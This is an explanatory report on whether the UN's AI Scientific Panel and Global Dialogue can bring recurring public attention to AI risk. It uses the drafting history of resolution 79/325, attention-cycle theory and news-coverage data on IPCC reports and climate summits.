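# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue as a source of recurring public attention to AI risk

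## What would a yearly UN calendar do for public attention to AI risk?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025. The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its main duty is to write a yearly report on research findings about the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The Panel presents this report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts at most two days. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary of the founding resolution, does not list publicity among the purposes. Still, a yearly report and meeting are much like the arrangement for climate change, where scientific assessments and summits regularly bring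 the subject back into the news. Could the UN's calendar do the same for AI risk (possible harm from AI through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, up to catastrophe)?

### The climate precedent

The UN established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review the state of climate science for governments. Its experts, nominated by governments and organisations, work in three groups that cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit warming. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) counts six large IPCC Assessment Reports in 37 years, about one every six years, and ties them closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, the two best-known climate treaties. He also notes that the new AI Panel draws inspiration from the IPCC.

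The other half of the arrangement is the Conference of the Parties (COP), or climate summit, where the governments that have joined the UN climate convention meet every year to negotiate. Campaigners and journalists come too. The 2010 summit in Cancún ran from 29 November to 10 December.

Climate change has a major scientific report every several years and a summit every year, on separate dates. For AI, the report and the meeting both come every year, at almost the same time. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. AI therefore gets a scientific report far more often than climate change does. However, most of the newsworthy events fall in a single week, although the Panel can issue shorter papers at other times of the year.

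### Why attention to a risk fades

This matters mainly because public concern may not simply follow the size of a danger. In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American interest in a domestic problem moves through an "issue-attention cycle", largely regardless of whether the problem is getting better or worse.

The cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a harmful condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it. The second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", begins when a dramatic series of events, or something else, frightens the public, who also feel sure that society can fix the problem fairly soon. In the third stage, people slowly realize that a real solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from those who benefit from the current situation. Downs's example was the car, which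 causes smog and traffic jams but also gives millions of people their mobility. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people lose heart, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By this time a newer issue has usually entered its own stage of alarmed discovery. In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

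A yearly calendar could do most for public attention during the limbo stage of Downs's cycle. Downs wrote that institutions governments create while interest is high almost always outlive that interest and often continue to have some effect. He also thought that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than problems the public has never discovered. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle against the record of government organisations. They found that organisational activity peaks during the height of public concern or just after it, and that successors tend to replace the original bodies. If that pattern holds for the UN, the Panel and the Dialogue could outlast the interest that produced them, though perhaps not in their present form.

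It is less certain that AI risk will go through the cycle at all. Downs thought a problem does so when it hurts a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting or no longer is. AI risk meets the first two conditions fairly well, though its gravest forms are forecasts that have not yet hurt anyone. It does not meet the third, because the subject is not dull. Downs was also writing about one country's domestic affairs, so applying his cycle to a worldwide technology takes it beyond what he described.

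A later theory attributes the fading more to competition than to weariness. In the public arenas model of Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), newspapers, broadcasters, parliaments and other "arenas" each have a limited carrying capacity, so problems compete for space. Drama and novelty help a problem gain attention, but repetition weakens its appeal. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become famous, a larger number hold some public attention because professionals and activists work to maintain it, and most remain marginal.

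Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned part of this model into mathematics. Let v(t) be a subject's share of all attention at time t. Its potential share at the next step is

v(t) + α × [v(t) − v(t−1)] + noise

where α measures how eagerly media and their users chase whatever is rising. The model then sets any negative value to zero and rescales all the shares so that they add up to one, which means that a gain for one subject is a loss for others. Take a subject that has just gone from 1% to 2% of attention, with α at 0.5. Leaving out noise and rescaling, it moves on to 2.5%. If it then slips to 2.2%, the same term drags it down further, to 2.05%. Trend-chasing speeds up the rise and the fall alike.

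Its makers call this a toy model. They did not fit it to data, and they deliberately left out outside shocks such as wars and earthquakes. A scheduled report is also a push from outside, but it is useful because it does not depend on α. The report comes out in July whether or not anyone was talking about AI risk in June.

*Situation or Social Problem* questioned whether problems always compete for attention in a zero-sum game, because the 475 newspaper articles on homelessness it analysed varied in how far they presented homelessness as a social problem at all. Similarly, a business story about a new AI product can contain three paragraphs on its dangers, in which case heavy coverage of AI makes room for AI risk. A yearly UN calendar would have to produce lasting coverage, but Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, argued that theories of this kind mostly describe the first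 burst of coverage and offer little explanation of how it lasts.

### What a date in the diary changes

A scheduled event is a report release or a meeting whose date people know in advance. It could help keep public attention from fading by influencing newsrooms, officials and campaigners.

A known date makes an event easier for newsrooms to plan for. For *Making News by Doing Work*, Tuchman (1973) spent a little over two years observing a television station and a daily newspaper in one American city. She found that journalists sort events largely by how they happen. A fire is "spot news", which nobody can plan for, while a bill on its way through a legislature is "continuing news", with dates that let an editor predict the work and assign staff. *Newsmaking and sensemaking*, a study of another local American station, found a similar routine, in which staff plan around the day's expected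 events and revise the plan when a story breaks. Editors can therefore plan coverage of a UN report before any reporter has read it, but they can also drop it if another story breaks on the morning of the launch.

Tuchman's study is limited evidence, however, because it considered only events that journalists had already judged newsworthy. Nearly all the examples of continuing news that her journalists gave were also confrontations within or between recognised institutions, such as trials, wars and diplomacy. A scheduled date helps an editor who already wants to cover a story, but it does not make the story newsworthy.

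Officials are the second route to public attention. A minister who attends a meeting needs something to say there, and journalists can ask a government that stays away why it did. Manuel Adolphsen's book-length study of UN climate summits starts from the observation that global governance is mostly invisible to ordinary citizens, except at high-level summits. He found that prominent governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) know this and deliberately use the summits for publicity.

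Campaigners can time their own reports, protests and briefings to the event, when reporters are looking for material. Lück, Wozniak and Wessler (2016), in *Networks of coproduction*, interviewed 78 journalists and NGO representatives about the climate summits and concluded that the unusual conditions there temporarily blur the line between the two professions, so that they partly produce interpretations of the event together. Some organisations also pay for journalists to attend. IIED, a research institute on environment and development, describes a fellowship programme that took 37 reporters from 28 countries to one climate conference. Nearly 400 had applied, and many of the countries concerned would otherwise have had no press there. Many reporters can therefore want to cover a summit even where newsrooms cannot afford the trip, and inviting every country does not ensure coverage in all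 of them.

The UN has started to use the same methods for AI. In its press release of 1 July 2026, it gave the hour of the launch, offered Panel members for interviews and promised that more than 30 of them would be in Geneva for the Dialogue. But the research on officials and campaigners comes from climate summits that were already big news, so it doesn't show whether a new two-day meeting could prompt the same behaviour.

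### Baseline and spike

Any claim about attention needs a measure. A subject's baseline is its ordinary level of coverage, and a spike is a short rise above that level around an event. The spike ratio is coverage in the week of the event divided by the baseline.

A small, lasting rise in coverage can add more stories over a year than a one-week spike, even though the spike is much easier to see on a chart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of newspapers runs 40 stories on AI risk in an ordinary week and 100 in the week of the Panel's report. The spike ratio is 100 / 40 = 2.5, but the 60 extra stories add less than 3% to the year's baseline of 52 × 40 = 2,080. Now suppose instead that the report causes no visible spike, but some editors assign a reporter to the subject and ordinary coverage rises from 40 stories a week to 44. That adds 208 stories over a year, more than three times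 as many as the spike.

The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 400 stories a week, the same 60 extra stories would give a ratio of only 1.15. This matters for AI because several of the studies that *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reviews found a sharp rise in coverage of the technology, and a report that would have stood out when coverage was low may barely show when it is high. The ratio also doesn't separate the effect of the report from the effect of other events in the same week, so somebody has to check whether the stories mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

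### Four conditions

The UN's calendar can give AI risk recurring visibility only if the cycle continues, the press covers it, the coverage concerns AI risk, and something remains after the event ends. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), all four would hold about 41% of the time.

A yearly UN calendar can draw recurring attention to AI risk only if the cycle continues. Editors, ministries and campaign groups form habits around events they expect to recur, and so far there has been one Dialogue and one preliminary report. The General Assembly may decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the September 2024 UN agreement that called for them.

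Press coverage has to mean general news that people outside the field see. A hundred articles in policy newsletters would show that specialists had noticed, but they were already paying attention to AI risk.

The event could also get plenty of coverage without drawing attention to AI risk. The resolution directs the Dialogue towards the UN's development goals and closing digital divides between and within countries, and the preliminary report covers seven fields, with subjects including agriculture, education and culture. An article on the Panel's findings about AI in farming is coverage of the Panel, but it doesn't draw public attention to misuse or loss of control. Anyone counting stories that mention the Panel would have to separate those that discuss such risks from those that don't. They would also have to include more than one country and more than one kind of newspaper, because the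 risks that readers hear about may differ with both.

The last condition is that the event has a lasting effect, such as a higher baseline of attention, reporters who now follow the subject, or a finding that people still cite in arguments months later. Scheduled events can fail this condition while meeting all the others. Donella Meadows (1995), in *Environmentalism Isn't a Fad, but a Bedrock Story*, complained that American journalists had come to discuss the environment on "one obligatory day per year", Earth Day, and then declare it a defunct issue. Earth Day drew press coverage of the environment every April, but by her account little of that attention lasted into May.

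## What did the General Assembly decide, and which dates does it fix?

The UN's yearly calendar for AI is based on General Assembly resolution 79/325, which is four pages long. During seven months of negotiations, governments dropped several provisions that might have brought the Panel and the Dialogue more publicity.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments committed to creating both bodies but left the details of how they would work to later talks. According to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*, the President of the General Assembly put the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain in charge of those talks. As co-facilitators, they wrote the drafts and sought wording every government could accept. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*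 (2025) begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025 and lists eight readings of the drafts in April and May alone.

The talks first produced the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of the consultations dated 28 February. Much of what it outlined would have helped with publicity. Under this outline, the Panel would publish assessments "at least once per year" and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies. Its reports would come out before the Dialogue, in all six UN languages, with short and accessible summaries.

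Resolution 79/325 leaves out the early warnings, the translations and the accessible summaries. It requires the Panel to present its report at the Dialogue but doesn't require it to publish the report beforehand. The Panel can still choose to do all of these things, and in 2026 it did release its report before the Dialogue.

The drafts after February differed most in the size of the Panel, the place of the Dialogue and the kind of text governments would agree on.

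| Text | Panel | Dialogue | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | No size given | At least once a year, beside other UN meetings | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts, plus 40 advisers | New York in September 2025, Geneva in 2026 | Co-Chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 members | First meeting in Geneva in 2026 | Summary, plus a declaration whenever the Dialogue meets in New York |
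| Second revision, 4 June | 40 members | Up to two days; Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | Summary, plus a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | 40 members | As before, with the two cities alternating | Summary, plus a General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | 40 members | As before | Summary, plus a negotiated declaration |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | 40 members | As before | Summary, plus common understandings |

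The zero draft, the first full text, planned the most prominent opening. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a first Dialogue in New York in September 2025, with a segment for heads of state and government. Leaders of that rank and many reporters come to New York every September for the start of the General Assembly's session. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) puts the first meeting in Geneva in 2026 instead, although CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the same May draft as still aiming for 2025. The final resolution kept only a launch meeting in September 2025 and doesn't specify how senior the Dialogue's speakers should be.

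In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) called the wait until 2026 "an eternity in AI timelines". That is fair, but the Panel had no members in September 2025, so a Dialogue held then would have had no scientific report to present, and journalists would have had only the speeches to cover.

The revisions hardly changed the number of reports, but they did change the number of other scheduled events. Under the first revision, the Panel would have reported on its progress twice a year to a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would also have chosen the date and place of each Dialogue. The second revision, titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* like the later ones, removed the Plenary and cut the updates to one a year. The third allowed updates "up to twice" a year. Two standing meetings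 a year in New York would have given AI two more scheduled events, though a progress report to diplomats may not interest many editors.

The written result could matter more for news coverage. Governments that must agree on a text can clash over it, and Tuchman's continuing stories were mostly confrontations. A summary that two ambassadors write on their own authority gives reporters much less to follow. Under the first revision, the General Assembly would have adopted a declaration each time the Dialogue met in New York, which would have been every second year because the meetings alternate between cities. The United Nations' fourth revision replaced this with a single declaration, which the co-facilitators of the review of the Compact would negotiate and which companies and other groups could endorse. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats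 this as the main substantive change in that draft. The final text changed "negotiations" to "consultations" and dropped both the word "declaration" and the invitation to endorse the result.

Negotiators also tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. The second revision mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The third stated that the resolution does not cover military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists this first among the changes. The fourth revision applied the same limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the adopted resolution kept that wording.

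Autonomous weapons and AI in warfare are among the most dramatic uses of the technology, so the Panel probably gets less coverage because of the exclusion. It can still address the main subjects of AI risk, such as criminal misuse or loss of human control. But the boundary is unclear, because the same AI system can help a criminal gang or an army break into a computer network, and the resolution doesn't define "military purposes".

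The co-facilitators had hoped to finish earlier. In their letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) announced a last consultation for 11 June, to be followed shortly by a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. Six days after that consultation, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported serious concerns about whether the two bodies would protect human rights and work transparently. The third and fourth revisions followed, and a copy of the UN's document list in *AI governance cooperation* (2025) shows a fifth on 1 August.

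The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its official record. This means no government insisted on a vote, which is weaker than active support. Less than six months later, the United States insisted on a vote when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members.

### What the Panel has to produce

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out its decisions in 12 numbered operative paragraphs. The first requires the Panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

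A "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive" report should help governments decide what to do without making the decision for them. For example, the Panel could report that safety tests often fail to detect a certain dangerous ability and describe how different countries deal with this, but it could not call on governments to ban systems with that ability. The IPCC describes its own work in nearly the same words.

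The Panel must also base the report on existing research, so specialists will have seen many of its findings before. Both limits make headlines harder to write, because the report can't contain demands and will seldom contain discoveries. The Panel can still warn about risks, however. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) carries a UN press release for the first Dialogue, which reports the Panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The resolution also gives governments no right to approve the report before its release.

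Apart from the annual report, the Panel can issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on one subject, "as it deems necessary". The resolution doesn't fix their number or dates. Briefs are the Panel's best means of responding to an accident or a new AI system without waiting for the next annual report. The Panel had started publishing them by November 2026, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University.

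The Panel's Co-Chairs also update the General Assembly on its work "up to twice a year" and hear governments' views. These sessions could bring AI back into the news at other times, but the resolution sets no minimum number. Reporters can therefore count on only the annual report and its presentation at the Dialogue.

### What the Dialogue consists of

The resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share experience. It lists seven subjects for discussion, starting with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Each Dialogue lasts at most two days and has a plenary meeting open to governments and other groups, with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The 2010 Cancún climate summit lasted twelve days, which gave reporters far more time to follow a dispute.

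The launch meeting of 25 September 2025 was shorter still. The United Nations' concept note, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), scheduled three hours, about two of them for statements by governments, UN bodies and other groups. Each delegation was given three minutes, with an automatic microphone cut-off. That left time for about 40 speakers, while the UN has 193 member states.

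Under the resolution, the Dialogue takes place "in the margins" of other UN conferences, alternating between Geneva and New York. This means it is held beside a larger meeting, at about the same time and place, rather than in a week of its own. In 2026 it was held alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. In 2027 it will be held alongside the STI Forum, a UN meeting on science, technology and innovation for the development goals.

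This arrangement saves money and brings in people who would not have travelled for a two-day meeting, but the Dialogue has to share whatever press is there with its host. ITU's letter of invitation listed the Dialogue for 6–7 July and AI for Good for 7–10 July at the same exhibition centre in Geneva, so they overlapped on the Dialogue's second day. The change of host could also influence the subject. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), one of the first Dialogue's Co-Chairs welcomed the choice of the STI Forum as a "clear bridge" between the two processes and called for coherent agendas. A closer tie to a forum on development goals may not help draw attention to AI risk.

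For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and write a summary, which governments do not negotiate.

The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings feed into the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. De Mooij's commentary for the Center on International Cooperation says this sets a higher standard for the second cycle. The understandings are also the only text in the arrangement that governments have to agree on, so they are the most likely source of a public dispute. The resolution does not provide for another such text at any later Dialogue.

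The remaining paragraphs cover help for developing countries, staff, voluntary donations, and the General Assembly's option to decide during the review whether the two bodies continue.

### How the UN chooses the 40 members

The Panel's credibility with reporters depends partly on its members, and the drafts proposed three ways of choosing them. Under the zero draft, the UN Secretary-General would have appointed the 20 experts and the General Assembly would have elected the 40 advisers. The first revision would have created an appointment committee of 20 people, half nominated by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General. From the second revision onwards, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

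The resolution kept this last method and added conditions. The Secretary-General must publish the criteria, choose people for their expertise in AI and related fields, and balance the membership by region and gender. No more than two members may have the same nationality or the same affiliation. UN employees cannot serve.

Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so during their term. The second revision had only encouraged disclosure. The final rule still doesn't bar people with ties to AI companies or require the UN to publish what members disclose.

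About one in 65 of the more than 2,600 candidates got a place. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates independently. The members then elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as Co-Chairs. Their election satisfies the rule that one Co-Chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. It also gives the Panel two Co-Chairs whom many editors already know.

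The members serve a three-year term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The same people can therefore present the reports of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and reporters will have time to get to know them. All 40 places then become vacant on the same day, and the resolution doesn't specify whether members can serve again.

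### The calendar

For future events, the resolution gives years, host conferences and, for the launch and the review, a session of the General Assembly, but no days or months. UN officials, the Panel and the organisers of other conferences settled the rest later.

| Date | Event | What the resolution fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | Launch meeting in New York | The General Assembly's high-level week of 2025 |
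| 31 October 2025 | Appointment of the first Dialogue's Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia | No date |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | No date, only "in a time-bound manner" |
| 1 July 2026 | Release of the Panel's preliminary report | No date, only a presentation at the Dialogue |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Dialogue, in Geneva | Year, city and host conference |
| 8 September 2026 | Co-Chairs' summary | No date |
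| 16 October 2026 | Appointment of the second Dialogue's Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea | No date |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York | Year, city and host conference |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | The General Assembly's eighty-second session |

The resolution's timeline covers only two Dialogues. From 2028 onwards, the resolution sets only a general rule of one Dialogue a year, alternating between the two cities, and names no host conference. Mishra and Manger praised the resolution for its detail and explicit timelines, which may be fair compared with most UN promises about AI.

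Newsrooms can plan coverage of the second Dialogue even though the resolution doesn't fix its dates. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the meeting for 3–4 May 2027, and those dates were public by mid-November 2026, which left more than five months to assign a reporter and book a flight. The report's release is harder to plan for because the resolution ties it to the Dialogue without setting a day. If the Panel again publishes about a week before the meeting, the next report will appear in late April 2027.

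The Co-Chairs' summary is the least suitable for news coverage because it came out two months after the first Dialogue, when the meeting was no longer news. The word "finally" in the title of CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) suggests that even people who follow the process closely had been waiting for it. A summary published on the last day would have given reporters in Geneva a document to write about.

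The first two Dialogues open only about ten months (301 days) apart, on 6 July 2026 and 3 May 2027, because AI for Good takes place in July and the STI Forum in May. The new Co-Chairs have 199 days between their appointment and their meeting, compared with their predecessors' 248, and must also seek the common understandings. The Panel's second report is therefore due two months sooner than it would be after a full year, but the Panel still has more than twice the 139 days it had between its members' appointment and the preliminary report.

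A moving date may also make editors less likely to cover the Dialogue out of habit. Earth Day falls on the same date every April, so editors don't have to look it up. If the Dialogue stays with the same host conferences in Geneva and New York, it will fall in July in even years and May in odd years, with gaps alternating between about ten and fourteen months. The third Dialogue would then take place in July 2028, if the series continues after the September 2027 review.

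## How much attention do IPCC reports and climate summits bring?

Climate change has had IPCC reports and yearly summits since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to count the news articles that follow them. Summits raise news coverage for a few weeks in most countries, while IPCC reports do so less reliably. Neither has prevented long slumps in coverage, including the current one.

### Newspapers in 27 countries

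Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, made one of the widest comparisons. They searched 37 leading newspapers in 27 countries, including Germany, China, Yemen and Papua New Guinea, and found 152,125 articles from 1996 to 2010 that mentioned climate change, including articles mainly about other subjects. They divided each newspaper's monthly count by the total number of articles it published that month, so that a country wouldn't seem more interested in climate change just because its newspapers published more articles.

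On average, 0.62% of articles mentioned climate change, or about one in 160. Stem cell and human genome research got significantly less coverage in Germany, France and the United States, even though other scholars had described that coverage as hype.

Coverage of climate change peaked during climate summits, including those in Kyoto, The Hague, Bonn and Bali. The 2009 summit in Copenhagen coincided with one of the highest peaks. Coverage also peaked after IPCC Assessment Reports.

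The size of a peak depended heavily on where the newspaper was. During the Bali summit, coverage in Indonesian newspapers was 3.2 times its level in the six months before and after, compared with an average of 1.4 times in the other countries. Many countries take turns hosting climate summits, but the Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, which limits any similar effect to Switzerland and the United States.

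Ordinary coverage also rose over the period. In the 1990s, climate change appeared in about 0.2% of articles or fewer in most of the countries. By the second half of the 2000s, the share was typically four to eight times higher, but 2.9 times higher in India and more than 16 times higher in Indonesia. Most of this increase came abruptly in late 2006 and early 2007, and coverage then stayed high until the end of 2009.

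That step is the best example of a lasting rise in baseline attention to climate change. It coincided with the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, but also with Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and Nicholas Stern's study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Schmidt and colleagues mention all three but don't measure how much each contributed. The episode suggests that a scientific report can help raise the baseline when other events also draw attention to the subject, but it is weak evidence that a report can do so alone.

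### Summits compared with reports

A peak in coverage doesn't show what caused it, so *What drives media attention for climate change?* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2013) tested possible causes in Australia, Germany and India. The study measured the monthly share of articles on climate change in two leading newspapers from each country over the same 15 years. It then used time series regression to estimate how much that share rises in months with a certain kind of event, after allowing for the other influences in the model, such as the weather.

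UN climate summits raised coverage in all three countries. IPCC reports raised it only in Germany, according to the team's summary, *Climate Change Coverage* by Schmidt, Schäfer and Ivanova (2013). Extreme weather also had an effect only in Germany. The team concluded that politics drives climate coverage more than the weather or new scientific knowledge does.

This would be discouraging for the Panel, whose main product is a scientific report, but the result for reports is much less certain than the result for summits. There was a summit nearly every year from 1996 to 2010, while the IPCC completed only two Assessment Reports in that time, in 2001 and 2007, each in several parts. With so few releases, a regression can easily miss a real effect. The study found no reliable effect of IPCC reports in Australia and India, but they may still have had one.

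A later study covered more countries and found less growth. *Climate change in news media across the globe* (Hase, Mahl and colleagues, 2021) analysed 71,674 articles from ten countries between 2006 and 2018. Attention often rose with political and scientific events, including summits, and to some extent with events in wider society. It was considerable but no longer increasing, although the study period began during the earlier rise and included the 2015 Paris summit. Summits gave journalists regular occasions to write about climate change over these thirteen years, but coverage did not grow steadily.

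### The spike ratio of a summit and of a report

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder has the longest-running monthly figures. According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), the observatory follows 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. It searches for "climate change" and "global warming" in 14 languages. Its monthly summaries give the percentage change in newspaper coverage, which is enough to calculate a rough spike ratio.

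The latest summit with published figures took place in Belém, Brazil, from 10 to 21 November 2025. Set newspaper coverage in October 2025 at 100. It rose 23% in November, according to MeCCO's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025), so November stands at 123. Measured against the month before, the ratio is

123 / 100 = 1.23

One month is a weak baseline. MeCCO's *A crucial turning point* (2025) reports that coverage was 10% lower in October than in September. With October set at 100, September is about 111 and the two months average 105.6, which lowers the ratio to 1.16. Adding December, the month after the summit, to the baseline would raise the ratio because coverage dropped sharply that month.

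In August 2021, the IPCC published the part of its sixth Assessment Report on the physical science of climate change. Newspaper coverage that month rose 6.5% from July, according to MeCCO's *Nothing cool about it* (2021). July coverage was already 4% above June, according to MeCCO's *A comprehensive architecture to meet our climate ambitions* (2021). August coverage was therefore about 1.07 times July's and 1.09 times the average of June and July.

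By either method, the summit raised monthly coverage more than the report did. But a report launch is much shorter than a month, so monthly figures may understate its peak. If all the extra coverage in August 2021 fell within seven days and the rest of the month was like July, coverage that week was about 29% above normal. If all the extra coverage in November 2025 fell within the summit's twelve days, coverage on those days was about 60% above normal. The summit's increase is still larger, but the size of the gap depends on assumptions that can't be checked with monthly figures.

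By the same arithmetic, a short meeting can have little effect on a monthly total. If news coverage of AI doubled on both days of a Dialogue and was normal for the rest of a 30-day month, the month's total would rise by less than 7%.

Published percentages also give an estimate for the 2024 summit in Baku, Azerbaijan. Coverage in October 2025 was 23% lower than a year earlier, so October 2024 was at about 130 on the same scale. Coverage in November 2025 was 24% lower than a year earlier, so November 2024 was at about 162. The ratio of November to October 2024 is therefore about 1.25, although the US presidential election also took place that November.

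| Month | What happened | Coverage divided by the previous month's |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | IPCC report on the physical science | 1.07 |
| October 2021 | Run-up to the Glasgow summit | 1.22 |
| November 2024 | Baku summit | About 1.25 |
| January 2025 | No summit or IPCC report | 1.27 |
| November 2025 | Belém summit | 1.23 |

MeCCO's *The sobering realization that we're going completely in the wrong direction* (2021) reports the rise in coverage for October 2021. The Glasgow summit opened on the last day of that month, so most of the increase came before it began. Journalists were already writing about the preparations, new national pledges and reports that other organisations had timed for the summit. A summit can therefore raise coverage in the month before it opens, and a ratio that uses that month as its baseline can understate the summit's effect.

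Other news can raise climate coverage about as much as a summit does. In January 2025, coverage rose 27% from December without any scheduled climate event. MeCCO attributes much of this to the wildfires around Los Angeles and the climate policies of the incoming Trump administration. December may have been a low starting point, though, since it followed a summit month and includes the holidays.

Another estimate of the IPCC's impact on media coverage in August 2021 is far higher. Bauer (2021), writing for the Global Strategic Communications Council, a network that promotes climate news, estimated that coverage of its monitored topics in "top-tier international media" rose 190% compared with June and July. That would be a ratio of 2.9, compared with MeCCO's 1.07. She attributed the rise to a very large number of stories about the IPCC report.

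Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. MeCCO counts every newspaper article with its search terms, including articles about fires or car sales that mention climate change in passing. The network followed only selected topics in selected outlets, which lowers the baseline and raises the ratio. The network also exists to promote such coverage, so the broader count is a safer guide to what ordinary readers saw.

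### Slumps that summits did not prevent

The ratios for Baku and Belém are nearly the same, but coverage during the Belém summit was about a quarter lower. Summits can keep producing spikes of the same relative size while overall coverage of climate change falls.

In 2025, coverage was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021, the record year. If October 2025 was a typical month, the Belém spike in November added only about 2% to the year's total. November 2025 ranked only 11th among the 22 Novembers in MeCCO's records, and December ranked 17th among the Decembers. The decline continued into 2026. MeCCO's *A huge harmful effect on the world and future generations* (2026) puts February's coverage 31% below that of February 2025.

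An earlier slump followed the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of it at the end of their data, in 2010. They suggested that slow negotiations had frustrated journalists and others, and that the financial and debt crisis had taken politicians' attention. Other researchers blamed newsroom cuts. Schmidt and colleagues doubted that staffing explained the main ups and downs. Their figures are shares of all articles, so shrinking newspapers could not have caused the decline in them.

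MeCCO's ranking of years suggests that the slump was long. The ten years with the most coverage are 2007 to 2009 and 2019 to 2025, which leaves out even 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. In MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2021), coverage in 2021 is 90% higher than in 2015 and more than double that of 2016, 2017 or 2018, so each of the three years after the Paris summit had less coverage than the summit year. MeCCO has added sources over time, which could exaggerate the growth somewhat but is unlikely to explain differences this large.

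The pattern resembles the later stages of Downs's cycle, with summits providing the occasional revivals. But coverage of climate change rebounded strongly in 2019 and, after falling 23% in the pandemic year of 2020, reached its record high in 2021. The yearly summits may have helped keep specialist reporters and campaigners at work in between. Article counts can't show whether they did, because there is no comparable case in which the summits stopped.

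In the United States, the usual spike in coverage during the summit did not occur in 2025. The five leading newspapers that MeCCO follows published 362 articles on climate change in November, fewer than in any other month of the year except May. In a comment that MeCCO reprints, the journalist Chris Mooney noted that the US government had sent no representatives to Belém, which removed some possible stories, but he thought general fatigue with the subject mattered more. According to Covering Climate Now's *COP30 Moves Ahead Without the US*, no US television network sent reporters.

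Mooney's explanation is a judgement based on a few months of data, and he presented it as one. MeCCO's figures are about as good as this field offers. Mike Schäfer, who worked on the studies of 27 and ten countries but not on MeCCO, says in Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025) that he knows of no better dataset with the same coverage over time.

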